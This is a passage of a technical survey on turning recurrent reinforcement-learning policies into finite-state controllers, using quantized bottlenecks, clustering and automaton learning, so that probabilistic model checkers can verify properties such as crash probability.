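# Finite-state abstractions of recurrent reinforcement-learning policies and their verification against environment models

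## Recurrent policies and why they resist model checking

Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error in an environment. When the current sensor reading omits relevant information, the policy needs memory. Designers usually provide this with a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of real numbers from each step to the next. Such policies often perform well, but nobody can tell from the weights how likely they are to crash. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can compute the probability that a system satisfies a given property, but they need a model of the system with finitely many states. A recurrent network's real-valued memory does not fit this requirement. Since the late 2010s, researchers have replaced the network's memory with a few discrete states, run the resulting machine inside a model of the environment, and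 checked the combination.

### Environments with hidden state

A Markov chain consists of a set of states and, for each state, a probability distribution over the next state. The future depends only on the current state. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds actions and rewards. The distribution over next states, $T(s' \mid s, a)$, depends on the current state $s$ and the chosen action $a$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state-action pair.

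A robot enters a hall to find its charging dock, which is on the left or the right with equal probability. A lamp at the entrance shines green for left and red for right. The robot drives forward to a junction, where it must turn. A turn towards the dock succeeds with probability 0.76, leaves the robot at the junction with probability 0.2 because the wheels slip, and ends in a crash with probability 0.04. A turn away from the dock always ends in a crash. The model has six states: the entrance and the junction, each with the dock on the left or on the right, plus "dock" and "crash", which the robot never leaves.

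If the robot's sensors revealed the full state, this would be an easy MDP. But the lamp is out of view at the junction, so the two junction states look the same. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this by adding a finite set $Z$ of observations and a function $O$ that assigns an observation to every state. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot et al., 2026) uses a deterministic $O$, which loses no generality because a modeller can include a noisy sensor's reading in the state.

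A policy for a POMDP maps the history of observations and actions to a distribution over actions. A memoryless policy uses only the latest observation. In the hall, a robot with a memoryless policy reaches the dock with probability at most 0.475, which it achieves by always turning left. Randomizing does worse, and an even mix of left and right gives 0.42. A robot that stores the colour of the lamp reaches the dock with probability 0.95.

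One bit of memory is enough here. In general, however, an optimal policy may need infinite memory, as Hudák and colleagues note. Planners often compress the history into a belief, a probability distribution over the states the system might be in, but the number of possible beliefs grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### Networks, controllers and two kinds of machine

A recurrent policy consists of two functions. The update $\hat\eta$ takes the previous hidden state and the new observation and returns the next hidden state, $h_t = \hat\eta(h_{t-1}, z_t)$, a vector of $d$ real numbers. The action rule $\hat\alpha$ maps $h_t$ to a distribution over actions. The design varies slightly between papers. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, also feed the last action into the update. Koul, Fern and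 Greydanus (2018), whose experiments in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* include Atari games, put a feature extractor before the update to process the images.

A finite-state controller has the same two parts but keeps its memory in a label. Formally, it is a tuple $(N, n_0, \alpha, \eta)$ consisting of a finite set $N$ of memory nodes, an initial node $n_0$, an action rule $\alpha(a \mid n, z)$ giving the probability of action $a$ in node $n$ under observation $z$, and an update rule $\eta(n' \mid n, z)$ giving the probability of moving to node $n'$. (Hudák and colleagues use $\delta$ for the action rule, while the other papers discussed here use it for the memory update.) Two nodes are enough for the robot. The controller starts in node 1, stays there on green and switches to node 2 on red. At the junction it turns left in node 1 and right in node 2.

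Carr and colleagues make the same point with a five-state example. Three of the states produce the observation "blue", the agent starts in any of these three with equal probability, and the task is to reach a target state with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always goes up reaches the target with probability 1/3, while a two-node controller that alternates between up and down meets the requirement.

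A finite-state machine with outputs is a Moore machine if its output depends only on its state, and a Mealy machine if its output also depends on the current input. The robot's two-node controller is a Mealy machine, because in node 1 it drives forward at the lamp and turns left at the junction. A deterministic Moore machine for the same job needs at least three nodes, one for each of the actions forward, left and right. Hudák and colleagues chose "Mealy-like" controllers because they can use fewer nodes.

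Researchers in this field use the word "Moore" loosely. The machines that Koul and colleagues extract are Moore machines in the textbook sense, with an action attached to every state. Carr and colleagues also describe their controllers as an extension of Moore machines, but their action rule takes both a node and an observation, which makes the controllers Mealy machines. Their earlier paper, *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020), uses the same wording. When comparing node counts across papers, it is safer to rely on the inputs to the action rule than on the label.

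### The properties

A property bounds the probability that a run of the system satisfies a given statement. The statements are written in linear temporal logic, which adds time operators to ordinary "and" and "not": $\lozenge$ (eventually), $\square$ (always), $\bigcirc$ (at the next step) and $\mathsf{U}$ (until). For example, the requirement "the probability of ever crashing is at most 0.05" is written $P_{\le 0.05}(\lozenge\, \mathit{crash})$. Most of what follows uses four types of property.

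| Type | Example for the robot | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | $P_{\ge 0.9}(\lozenge\, \mathit{dock})$ | The robot reaches the dock with probability at least 0.9 |
| Safety | $P_{\ge 0.95}(\square\, \neg \mathit{crash})$ | With probability at least 0.95 the robot never crashes |
| Avoid X until a | $P_{\ge 0.9}(\neg \mathit{crash} \;\mathsf{U}\; \mathit{dock})$ | The robot reaches the dock, without a crash on the way, with probability at least 0.9 |
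| Expected reward or cost before a goal | $E_{\le 3}(\lozenge\, \mathit{end})$ | The robot needs at most three steps on average before the run ends |

The safety row restates the crash requirement in terms of runs that never crash, since every run either crashes at some point or never does. In the hall, the first and third rows are also equivalent, because a crashed robot never moves again. They differ in a model where the robot can hit something and keep driving.

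Hudák and colleagues define the expected reward for targets that the system reaches with probability one. The robot sometimes crashes and then never reaches the dock, so it makes sense to use the expected number of steps until it docks or crashes, which is what "end" means in the table.

Temporal logic can also express tasks that never finish, such as a patrol that keeps returning to A and goes on to B after each visit. For these tasks, Carr and colleagues translate the formula into an automaton that tracks progress and combine it with the POMDP.

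All of these are statements about a model. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that a proof covers the model and not the actual system. If the real wheels slip more often than one time in five, the robot's real crash probability differs from the computed one, and checking the model will not reveal the difference.

### Why a controller is easy to check

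Put the two-node controller into the hall and no choices remain open. What is left is a Markov chain whose states are pairs of environment state and memory node. Let $x$ be the probability of an eventual crash from the left-hand junction with the controller in node 1. One turn leads to a crash with probability 0.04, to the dock with probability 0.76, and back to the same pair with probability 0.2, so

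$$x = 0.04 + 0.2\,x, \qquad x = 0.05.$$

The right-hand junction with node 2 gives the same equation. The controller's crash probability is therefore exactly 0.05, which just satisfies $P_{\le 0.05}(\lozenge\, \mathit{crash})$, even though a single turn carries a risk of only 0.04. Similarly, the expected number of steps from the junction solves $y = 1 + 0.2\,y$, which gives 1.25, and the drive from the entrance adds one more.

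In a larger system, each pair $i$ has one unknown, $x_i$, and one linear equation, $x_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\, x_j$, where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from pair $i$ to pair $j$. The unknown is 1 for pairs that already satisfy the target and 0 for pairs that can never reach it. The solution covers runs of every length, and Carr and colleagues say such methods can handle billions of states.

### Why a network is not

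If a recurrent policy that has learned the task replaces the controller, its hidden state at the left-hand junction is some vector $h_1$. When the wheels slip, the network receives the observation "junction" again and updates its hidden state to $h_2$. Another slip produces $h_3$. The controller stayed in node 1 after every slip, but the network moves to a new hidden state each time, so the single equation becomes a sequence that may never return to an earlier unknown: $x_1 = 0.04 + 0.2\,x_2$, then $x_2 = 0.04 + 0.2\,x_3$, and so on. These equations also assume that the network still turns left after every slip, which is not guaranteed.

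In the hall, one could stop after ten slips, because only about one run in ten million gets that far. Stopping early soon becomes inadequate in larger environments. With four possible observations at each step and runs of fifty steps, there are $4^{50}$, or about $10^{30}$, observation histories, and each can lead to a different hidden state.

Computers store each hidden state as a finite string of bits, so a recurrent network has finitely many memory configurations, but the number is too large for this to help much. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard recurrent architecture, carries two vectors from step to step. With 32 units, these vectors contain 64 numbers, which in 32-bit arithmetic have up to $2^{2048}$ configurations, roughly $10^{616}$. The network surely visits only a tiny fraction of them, but there is no general way to determine in advance which ones, or to show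 that they are few enough to enumerate.

Hudák and colleagues write that the exact value of a recurrent policy is generally intractable, so one approximates it by simulating the policy in the POMDP and averaging the results. Ten thousand runs of the robot would estimate the crash probability with a standard error of about 0.002. That is precise enough for many purposes, but not for deciding whether a policy whose true crash probability is close to 0.05 lies above or below that threshold.

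Another approach is to encode the network's arithmetic as logical constraints or as a mixed-integer program and give it to a solver. Carr and colleagues object that such methods scale exponentially in the number of variables and depend on rectified linear units, a piecewise-linear kind of neuron that LSTMs do not use. A solver also needs a fixed number of steps, because the recurrent network is usually unrolled into a feedforward one with a layer for every step, whereas a property such as "ever crashing" has no fixed number of steps.

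Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* that recurrent networks with rational weights and a simple piecewise-linear activation can simulate every Turing machine, and that about 1,000 neurons are enough for a universal one. Their construction stores an entire stack of bits in one neuron, as a base-4 fraction $q$ with the digits 1 and 3 standing for the bits 0 and 1. Pushing a 0 onto the stack replaces $q$ by $q/4 + 1/4$, pushing a 1 replaces it by $q/4 + 3/4$, and the network can read the top bit with one more linear operation. It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether a given neuron ever takes the value 0. The same question is decidable for networks of threshold neurons, because they have only finitely many states.

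The theorem has limited relevance to trained policies because it assumes unlimited precision. A policy that runs in 32-bit arithmetic is not a Turing machine, and the obstacle to model checking it is the large number of configurations. The remedy is to make the memory discrete, as it is in networks of threshold neurons.

Training a network first is useful because finding a good controller is much harder than checking one. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, showed that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy succeeds with more than a given probability. Practical planners settle for approximations, and Hudák and colleagues argue that these scale poorly because they must either unfold a huge space of beliefs or search a huge space of controllers. Training a network is a comparatively easy way to get a good candidate. If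 the candidate can then be turned into a controller, it can be checked by solving linear equations.

### Automata from recurrent networks in the 1990s

Turning recurrent networks into finite machines is older than deep reinforcement learning. In the early 1990s, researchers trained small recurrent networks to recognize regular languages, which are sets of strings whose membership a finite automaton can decide, such as all strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row. They then investigated whether the trained networks implemented automata internally.

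Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks*, found that the hidden states form clusters during training, and that reading a symbol moves the network from one cluster to another, much as an automaton changes state. In their conference paper, *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, they ran a standard clustering algorithm on the recorded hidden states, with a generous number of clusters (20, for instance), and treated each cluster as a state. To find a transition, they set the network to a cluster's centre, fed in a symbol, and looked up the centre nearest to the result. A minimization algorithm then merged states that behaved identically. This recovered the correct minimal automaton for the languages they tried, which needed between two and seven states.

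*Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) divides the output range of each of the $N$ state neurons into $q$ equal intervals, which gives a grid of $q^N$ cells. The method searches the grid breadth-first from the initial state and creates an automaton state whenever the network enters a new cell. Most cells stay empty, so the search remains feasible. Different values of $q$ can give different automata from the same network, and several of these may fit the training strings perfectly. Omlin and Giles preferred the smallest $q$ whose automaton explained the training data.

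Both groups found that their networks became less reliable on long strings. In 14 of the 15 networks that Zeng and colleagues tested, the clusters began to merge once the strings grew much longer than those in training, and eventually became indistinguishable. In Omlin and Giles's tests, networks trained on 1,000 strings misclassified 0.84% of strings of up to 15 symbols and 4.61% of random strings of 100 symbols. This matters for verification because a reachability probability covers runs of any length, and an automaton extracted from short strings can agree with the network on all of them but disagree on longer ones.

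Zeng and colleagues first tried the obvious fix of rounding a trained network's hidden values, but in their example this reduced accuracy on the training strings from 100% to 85%. They then applied the rounding during training. The network computed with the rounded values, while the learning rule used the slope of the underlying smooth function, because a step function has no useful gradient. These networks needed about 30% more passes through the training data, but their states remained stable on strings of any length. For the language without three consecutive 0s, the network learned six discrete states, which minimization reduced to the correct four-state automaton.

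These networks only labelled strings as in or out of a language. They did not act in an environment, so there was nothing for a probabilistic model checker to compute. In 2018, Koul and colleagues extended the idea to recurrent policies, replacing accept and reject with actions. They knew of no earlier work that built finite-memory versions of such policies.

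## Making a network's memory discrete with quantized bottlenecks

Koul and colleagues first tried to train policies with discrete memory from the start, as Zeng and colleagues had done for languages. This was hard, and they never got a good policy for Atari games, although ordinary recurrent networks learned the same games. So they trained an ordinary network first and made its memory discrete afterwards. They wanted to explain policies, and they left the analysis of formal properties to future work. Carr and colleagues later adapted the method for model checking.

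The central component is the quantized bottleneck, a kind of autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder $E$, which turns a vector into a code, and a decoder $D$, which approximately reconstructs the vector from the code. In a quantized bottleneck, each number in the code can take only a few values.

### Training the two autoencoders

The method starts by running the trained network in its environment and recording, at every step, the hidden state $h_t$ and the feature vector $f_t$ that the network computes from the observation. Both must be made discrete, because a transition table needs inputs that recur, and two feature vectors computed from images are rarely identical. If the observations already come from a small, finite set, only the hidden states need an autoencoder.

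One autoencoder then learns to reproduce the recorded features and the other the recorded hidden states. For an input $x$, the output is

$$b(x) = D(\mathrm{quantize}(E(x))),$$

where "quantize" turns each of the $B$ numbers in the code into $-1$, $0$ or $1$. Koul and colleagues chose three values because a reader might be able to interpret them as a negative influence, no influence and a positive influence.

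The encoder's last layer has to produce numbers between $-1$ and $1$. The usual choice would be the hyperbolic tangent, but its slope near zero is about 1, so its output moves away from zero quickly and the middle value is hard to learn. The method uses a different function:

$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x).$$

The two terms have slopes $1.5$ and $-1.5$ at zero, which cancel, so the function is almost flat there and behaves like $4x^3$. For large positive or negative inputs it approaches $1$ or $-1$. If "quantize" rounds to the nearest value, inputs between about $-0.8$ and $0.8$ give a 0. With the plain hyperbolic tangent, the range would be only $-0.55$ to $0.55$.

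Rounding has no useful gradient, so the method needs a workaround like the one Zeng and colleagues used when they rounded during training. The version used here, the straight-through estimator, simply ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. *Remember what you did?* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, puts the trick into a formula. For a single unit with value $e$ and rounded value $q$, it reads

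$$\tilde e = e + \mathrm{sg}[\,q - e\,],$$

where "sg" (stop gradient) marks a term that the learning rule treats as a constant. Numerically $\tilde e$ equals $q$, but its derivative with respect to $e$ is 1.

Suppose a unit has the value 0.3, which rounds to 0, and the reconstruction would improve if the decoder received a larger number. The learning rule increases the unit's value, but the decoder keeps receiving 0 until that value passes 0.5, and then it receives 1. The gradient is therefore that of a slightly different function from the one the autoencoder computes, and Hudák and colleagues list this bias as a weakness of the method. The method still worked well enough for Koul and colleagues.

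### Inserting them into the network

The method then inserts both autoencoders into the network, one between the feature extractor and the recurrent unit, and the other in the loop between the recurrent unit's output and its input at the following time step. If both reconstructed their inputs perfectly, the network would behave exactly as before, but its memory now has to pass through $B$ three-valued units.

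The second autoencoder's position inside the loop matters. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the alternative of quantizing only what the rest of the policy reads from the memory. With a gated recurrent unit (GRU) on a task that requires two bits of memory, the discrete code carried only 1.06 bits, because the continuous hidden state behind it still carried information about the past. The robot policy in *Remember what you did?* has a similar design. Its action rule reads one of 128 discrete codes, but the LSTM that produces the codes keeps its real-valued state. Such a policy is not a finite-state controller, and a model checker would have to handle the same endless sequence of hidden states as before.

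Reconstruction is never perfect in practice, and errors can accumulate because each reconstructed hidden state is used to compute the next. If performance drops noticeably, Koul and colleagues fine-tune the modified network on recorded runs of the original, training it to match the original's probability distribution over actions. They found this much more stable than training on the chosen action alone, perhaps because the distribution also contains information about how close the other actions came to being chosen. They do not use reward at this stage because the aim is to describe the original network, not to improve on it.

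### From codes to a minimal machine

The modified network still computes its transitions with real-valued arithmetic. To get an explicit machine, Koul and colleagues run it again and record the previous memory code, the current feature code, the new memory code and the action at each step. Every distinct memory code becomes a memory node, and every distinct feature code becomes an observation symbol. With $p$ nodes and $q$ symbols, the transitions form a $p \times q$ table.

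A layer of $B$ three-valued units has $3^B$ possible codes, which is 81 for 4 units, 6,561 for 8 and about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$ for 64. The actual number of nodes is far smaller. For the game Pong with 64 units, it was 380. The number is small because a trained network visits only a small part of its space of hidden states, and the encoder often gives similar hidden states the same code. A recording also cannot contain more codes than it has steps. The 380 nodes are only the codes that occurred in the recording, so a longer or more varied recording might have produced more.

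Because the bottleneck rounds each unit separately, the designer cannot set the number of nodes in advance. Hudák and colleagues criticize this too and replace the three-valued units with a Gumbel-softmax layer that selects one of a fixed number of nodes.

The last step is minimization, which merges nodes that behave identically. The machine for the robot in the hall might have three nodes for the left-hand junction: $L_1$ on arrival, $L_2$ after one slip and $L_3$ after two or more. The algorithm first groups all nodes by their action, which puts these three together because all three have the action "turn left". It then splits a group whenever the same observation takes two of its members to different groups, and repeats this until no group splits. On the observation "junction", $L_1$ leads to $L_2$, $L_2$ leads to $L_3$, and $L_3$ leads back to itself. These transitions all stay inside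 the group, so the three nodes become one. The smaller machine takes the same actions as the larger one on every sequence of observations.

Koul and colleagues also merge observation symbols that cause the same transition from every node. If a machine's transitions do not depend on its observations, only one symbol remains.

### Tasks with a known answer

Koul and colleagues designed a family of tasks called Mode Counter to test whether the method recovers the right machine. The environment is in one of four hidden modes, each lasting a fixed number of steps, and the policy must choose the action that matches the current mode. It receives a reward of 1 at the end if every choice was correct. The observation is a number between 0 and 1 that reveals the mode at certain steps and is random at all others.

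The experiments used three versions of the environment. In Amnesia, every observation reveals the mode, so the policy needs no memory. In Blind, the observations are always random but the modes follow a fixed sequence, so the policy has to count steps. In Tracker, only the first observation of each mode is informative, so the policy has to remember the mode and count how long it has lasted.

The networks were small, with 8 hidden units, and learned the optimal policy by imitation. Koul and colleagues tried bottlenecks of 4 or 8 units for the memory and 4 or 8 for the features, giving twelve combinations across the three tasks. Immediately after the bottlenecks were inserted, four of the twelve networks had a perfect score over 50 test episodes. Most of the others scored 0.98 or 0.99, and one Blind network scored 0.78. After fine-tuning, eleven were perfect, and minimization reduced each of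 these to the minimal machine for its task, with 4 nodes for Amnesia and 10 for Blind and Tracker. One of the Tracker machines had 91 nodes before minimization.

The exception was Tracker with 4 units in each bottleneck. Its accuracy stayed at 98%, and minimization reduced the machine only from 58 nodes to 50. Either bottleneck alone gave perfect performance, so their errors must have compounded. The machine stayed large because minimization preserves all behaviour, including mistakes, and a machine that errs only after particular histories needs extra nodes to distinguish them.

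The Tomita grammars, seven simple languages over the symbols 0 and 1, show the same pattern. The two actions here are "accept" and "reject". With 16 memory units, extraction produced the known minimal machine for six of the seven languages, with 2 to 5 nodes each. The exception was grammar 6, which accepts a string if the numbers of 1s and 0s differ by a multiple of three. Three nodes are enough for this grammar, but the extracted machine had 11. The original network for this grammar was only 99% accurate.

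Koul and colleagues' results include a failure on grammar 5, although they describe grammar 6 as the only failure. With 8 memory units, the machine for grammar 5 had 115 nodes and was 96% accurate, while with 16 units it had 4 nodes and made no errors. A surprisingly large minimal machine is therefore a reason to suspect that the network or the quantization is making mistakes.

### Six Atari games

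Nobody knew in advance what the machines for the six Atari games would look like. The networks processed images and had 32 hidden units, and the bottlenecks were much larger than before, with 64 or 128 units for the memory and 100 or 400 for the features. To vary the training data, Koul and colleagues let each network play for a random number of steps and then added random actions with a probability of 0.3.

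The table lists the best-scoring bottleneck size for each game, and the one with the smallest machine where several sizes tied.

| Game | Original network | After insertion | After fine-tuning | Nodes before minimization | Nodes after | Symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 26 | 24 | 1 |
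| Boxing | 100 | 94 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 32 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 520 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

Scores stayed the same in four games but fell by almost half in Breakout and by about a fifth in Space Invaders. Quantization caused both drops, since minimization did not change any score.

Koul and colleagues trace the losses to rare situations that the autoencoders reconstructed badly. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board. The original network does this, but the quantized one does not, so the game times out. Such moments make up a tiny part of the recording, so an autoencoder that minimizes its average error gains very little from reconstructing them well. This also matters for verification, because a crash can depend on a rare situation too.

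The minimal machines seemed to show how each policy used its memory. In the Pong machine, a given observation symbol leads to the same next node from every node, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy needs no memory. The Freeway policy always moves up. The Bowling policy takes a fixed sequence of actions and then repeats a loop, whatever is on the screen. The policies for the other three games use both memory and observations.

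### Looking at the machine before minimization

*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with the original paper, casts doubt on minimal machines as a way to understand a policy, because minimization merges situations with quite different meanings. It shows four Pong frames that all lead to the same node of the minimal machine although the play looks different in each. Such merging makes the machine very hard to interpret, but it does not matter for model checking as long as the merged nodes behave identically.

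They therefore worked with the unminimized machine and simplified only the drawing. They replaced each unbranched chain of nodes with a single arrow labelled with the chain's length, and merged parallel arrows between the same two nodes. If the policy runs through a loop only once per visit, they unrolled it into the chain. They also shrank each stretch at the start or end of a game, where actions have no effect, to a single arrow. The remaining nodes are decision points, where different observations lead to different successors. There were surprisingly few. One Bowling machine had 630 nodes but only 5 decision points.

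In Pong, the simplified drawing contained a single decision point, which the policy reached once per round before entering one of three loops. To find out what the choice depended on, Danesh and colleagues developed a tool that compares two images and highlights the pixels responsible for the different branches. The images were almost identical, but the ball starts from a slightly different position in odd and even rounds, and this difference determined which loop the policy entered.

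Such a choice might not affect the score. Danesh and colleagues tested this with a procedure called functional pruning. At each decision point, the procedure removes the least used branch and redirects the machine to the most used one. The machine then plays the game again. If the score falls by no more than a set tolerance, the branch stays out and the procedure moves on to the next one.

They applied this to seven deterministic Atari games: those in the table except Freeway, plus Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. In every game, pruning removed all the decision points without lowering the score. One Space Invaders machine went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820. The pruned machines played a fixed sequence of actions that did not depend on the screen. Networks trained with R2D2, a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, gave the same result.

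Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic game a policy can win must have a fixed sequence of actions that wins it, but they were surprised that the trained networks were so close to such a sequence. The result shows that the networks' machines can do without the screen as long as the game unfolds the same way every time, but it does not mean that the networks themselves ignore the screen.

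The two papers also differ on Pong, where the policy needs no memory according to the first and no observations according to the second. Both descriptions can be correct for the same machine. One of the second paper's Pong machines had 383 nodes and no decision points, so it followed a fixed path. Its minimal version had 3 nodes, all of them decision points. Minimization merges all the steps that call for the same action, so the machine can no longer track its place in the sequence and has to select the next action from the image. In a deterministic game, the step number determines the image, and the image usually determines the next action, so both machines fit the recorded games equally well. They would behave differently as soon as the game departed from its usual course.

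The three-node Pong machine is less impressive for verification than it looks. If both the game and the policy are deterministic, a single run gives the exact score, and a model checker has no probabilities to compute.

### When the environment is random

Danesh and colleagues also studied three control tasks that involve chance. They reduced the CartPole policy, which balances a pole on a moving cart, to a machine with 4 nodes and 2 decision points that earned the full score of 500. It pushes the cart left until the pole's velocity crosses a threshold, then pushes right. The machine for Acrobot, in which the policy swings up a two-part arm, was equally simple.

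By contrast, pruning removed few decision points in Lunar Lander, where the policy has to land a spacecraft with three thrusters. The two machines went from 195 and 249 decision points to 184 and 230, so the observations do matter in this task.

Atari games with added randomness were harder still. The sequences of nodes from different episodes overlapped a little but were mostly separate. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the quantization may be inadequate, or that the networks may work by storing many separate action patterns and following whichever fits best. Either way, a table recorded in one set of episodes would cover only a small part of what happens in the next.

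### Why minimization lowered the Lunar Lander score

Minimization lowered scores in Lunar Lander and Acrobot, although it is supposed to preserve behaviour and never changed a score in the Atari experiments. In one Lunar Lander setting, the original machine scored 204.9, the pruned machine 197.3 and the minimized machine 147. In the other, the scores were 180.4, 172.2 and 165. The Acrobot scores fell slightly, from −77.1 to −80 and then −86.

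The probable cause is that the transition table was mostly empty, though this is inferred from the published numbers and Danesh and colleagues did not establish it. The machine that scored 204.9 had 1,389 nodes and 1,437 observation symbols, so its table had about two million cells. A recording fills at most one new cell per step, so even 100,000 steps would leave at least 95% of the table blank.

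The minimization algorithm that both papers use, which Paull and Unger published in 1959, was designed for tables with blanks. It can merge two nodes if no entries in the table conflict, so a blank never prevents a merger. Suppose that nodes $A$, $B$ and $C$ all fire the main engine. After a certain observation, $A$ leads to a node that fires the left engine and $C$ to one that fires the right engine. That observation never came up at $B$, so its entry is blank. $B$ is therefore compatible with both $A$ and $C$, but $A$ and $C$ are not compatible with each other. The algorithm has to merge $B$ with one of them or leave it on its own, and the recording doesn't show which choice matches the network. If it merges $B$ with $A$ and the observation later occurs at $B$, the machine fires the left engine, whatever the network would have done.

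Li and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in their analysis of minimal memory. They point out that a procedure that treats compatibility as transitive, allowing $A$ and $C$ to merge because both are compatible with $B$, will combine histories that must stay separate. An implementation with this mistake would do even more damage than one that only filled in blanks.

The other results fit this explanation. In a deterministic game, the machine uses only cells that the recording has filled, so bad guesses in other cells cannot affect the score. The CartPole tables had only 126 and 464 cells, which a recording could cover fairly well, and their scores did not change. In both Acrobot and Lunar Lander, the score fell more in the setting with the larger table.

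But this is only a handful of machines, and the published scores include no measure of spread. Landings vary, so part of the difference could be due to chance. One could easily test the explanation by counting how often the minimized machine uses a cell that was blank in the original table and checking whether those landings go worse, but Danesh and colleagues report no such count.

If the set of observations is finite and known, every cell of the transition table can be filled. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) describes a method that reconstructs a hidden state from each memory node and runs the network from that state once for every possible observation. With no blank cells, merging nodes with identical behaviour can no longer change what the machine does. Some entries will describe how the network responds to combinations of node and observation that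 never occurred in training, and whether those entries can be trusted is a separate problem for verification.

### Discrete memory in more recent policies

Recent work has returned to training with discrete memory from the start, an approach Koul and colleagues gave up on. Li and colleagues built a policy whose only memory is one code from a learned list. At each step, the policy computes a new vector from the previous code, the last action and the current observation, then replaces that vector with the nearest code on the list. The policy learns by imitating an expert.

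In the main task, a robot sees on which side to grasp an object and in which slot to place it, then has to wait before doing either. It needs two bits of memory during the wait, one bit after the grasp and none after the placement. Training became less reliable as the wait grew longer. Adding a second training goal helped: predicting the expert's actions at randomly chosen later steps. This goal is phased out before training ends. With this addition, 36 of 40 runs learned to keep the necessary information.

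Long delays are still a problem. On a standard memory benchmark, all 32 runs that had to carry two or three bits across 100 steps failed. In a maze of length 100, an ordinary GRU was more reliable than the discrete memory. These results support training an ordinary network first.

Li and colleagues also found that spare codes make learning easier. On a task that needs at least eight memory states, none of 24 runs succeeded with eight codes, 5 did with twelve codes, and 23 did with twenty-four codes. The same may be true of the quantized bottleneck, so it seems better to allow more codes than the expected machine needs and minimize the machine afterwards.

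Quantization can improve a policy. *Remember what you did?* reports an experiment in which a robot had to push a T-shaped block into three target areas, in any order but without repeating one. The robot succeeded in 94% of trials when its action rule used a discrete code, and in 60% when the rule used the continuous hidden state. The paper's explanation is that the continuous state contains too much detail about individual demonstrations, so the policy generalizes poorly to new situations. The LSTM's own memory stayed continuous in both versions, so the experiment does not show that a policy with fully discrete memory would do equally well.

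Autoencoders now have simpler alternatives for extracting a controller from a trained network. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) uses one method that groups nearby hidden states and another that gradually pushes a network's soft transitions towards deterministic ones.

*Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* compares three ways to make a network's memory discrete. The first is a quantized bottleneck trained after the network, as in the original method. The second trains the bottleneck together with the network, which sometimes gave better controllers but was less stable. The third drops the autoencoder and applies k-means++, a standard clustering algorithm, to the recorded hidden states. Clustering produced the best results overall. It also lets the designer choose the number of clusters and needs no gradients through a rounding step. The comparison covered only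 four benchmark environments, and the paper describes the best way to extract a finite-state machine from a recurrent network as an open problem.

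## Learning a controller from the network's behaviour

Lexpop, a system by Hudák and colleagues, trains a recurrent policy by reinforcement learning and records what the policy observes and does. It then uses only this recording to look for a small controller that would have acted the same way, and passes that controller to the model checker Storm. Unlike quantized bottlenecks and clustering, this extraction doesn't need the network's hidden states, so it works for any network architecture.

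The recording consists of sequences of pairs $(z_t, a_t)$, each an observation and the action that followed it. Lexpop runs 256 copies of the environment for 4,001 steps each, which gives a little over a million pairs. In many of the benchmark models some actions are illegal in some states, and Hudák and colleagues remove these from the policy's choices before recording. They found that this made extraction more stable and slightly affected performance. The controller therefore imitates the trained policy with illegal actions removed.

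Lexpop can process the recording with Alergia, an existing algorithm for learning automata, or with SIG, a new kind of neural network whose memory is discrete by design.

### Merging histories with Alergia

Carrasco and Oncina's Alergia algorithm (1994) learns probabilistic grammars from example strings. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) extended it to systems that respond to inputs, so that a model checker could analyse a black-box system from recordings of its behaviour. To extract a policy, one treats the policy as the system, with observations as inputs and actions as outputs.

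The algorithm first arranges the recording as a prefix tree. The root represents the empty history, each edge is labelled with an observation and the action that followed, and runs share a path until they first differ. Each node stores how often the policy chose each action after each observation.

Suppose a network has learned to steer the robot through the hall but makes a few mistakes, and the recording contains 1,000 runs, half of them with a green lamp. The table gives invented counts for some of the nodes.

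| Node | History | Times at the junction | Turned left | Turned right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $G_0$ | green lamp | 500 | 480 | 20 |
| $G_1$ | green lamp, one slip | 96 | 93 | 3 |
| $G_2$ | green lamp, two slips | 19 | 18 | 1 |
| $G_3$ | green lamp, three slips | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| $R_0$ | red lamp | 500 | 10 | 490 |

The policy turns left 96% of the time in $G_0$ and 97% of the time in $G_1$. To decide whether such a difference could be due to chance, Mao and colleagues use a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. Suppose that after the same observation the policy chose an action in a share $r_1$ of $n_1$ visits to one node and in a share $r_2$ of $n_2$ visits to another. The nodes pass if

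$$|r_1-r_2| < \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{2}}\,\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right).$$

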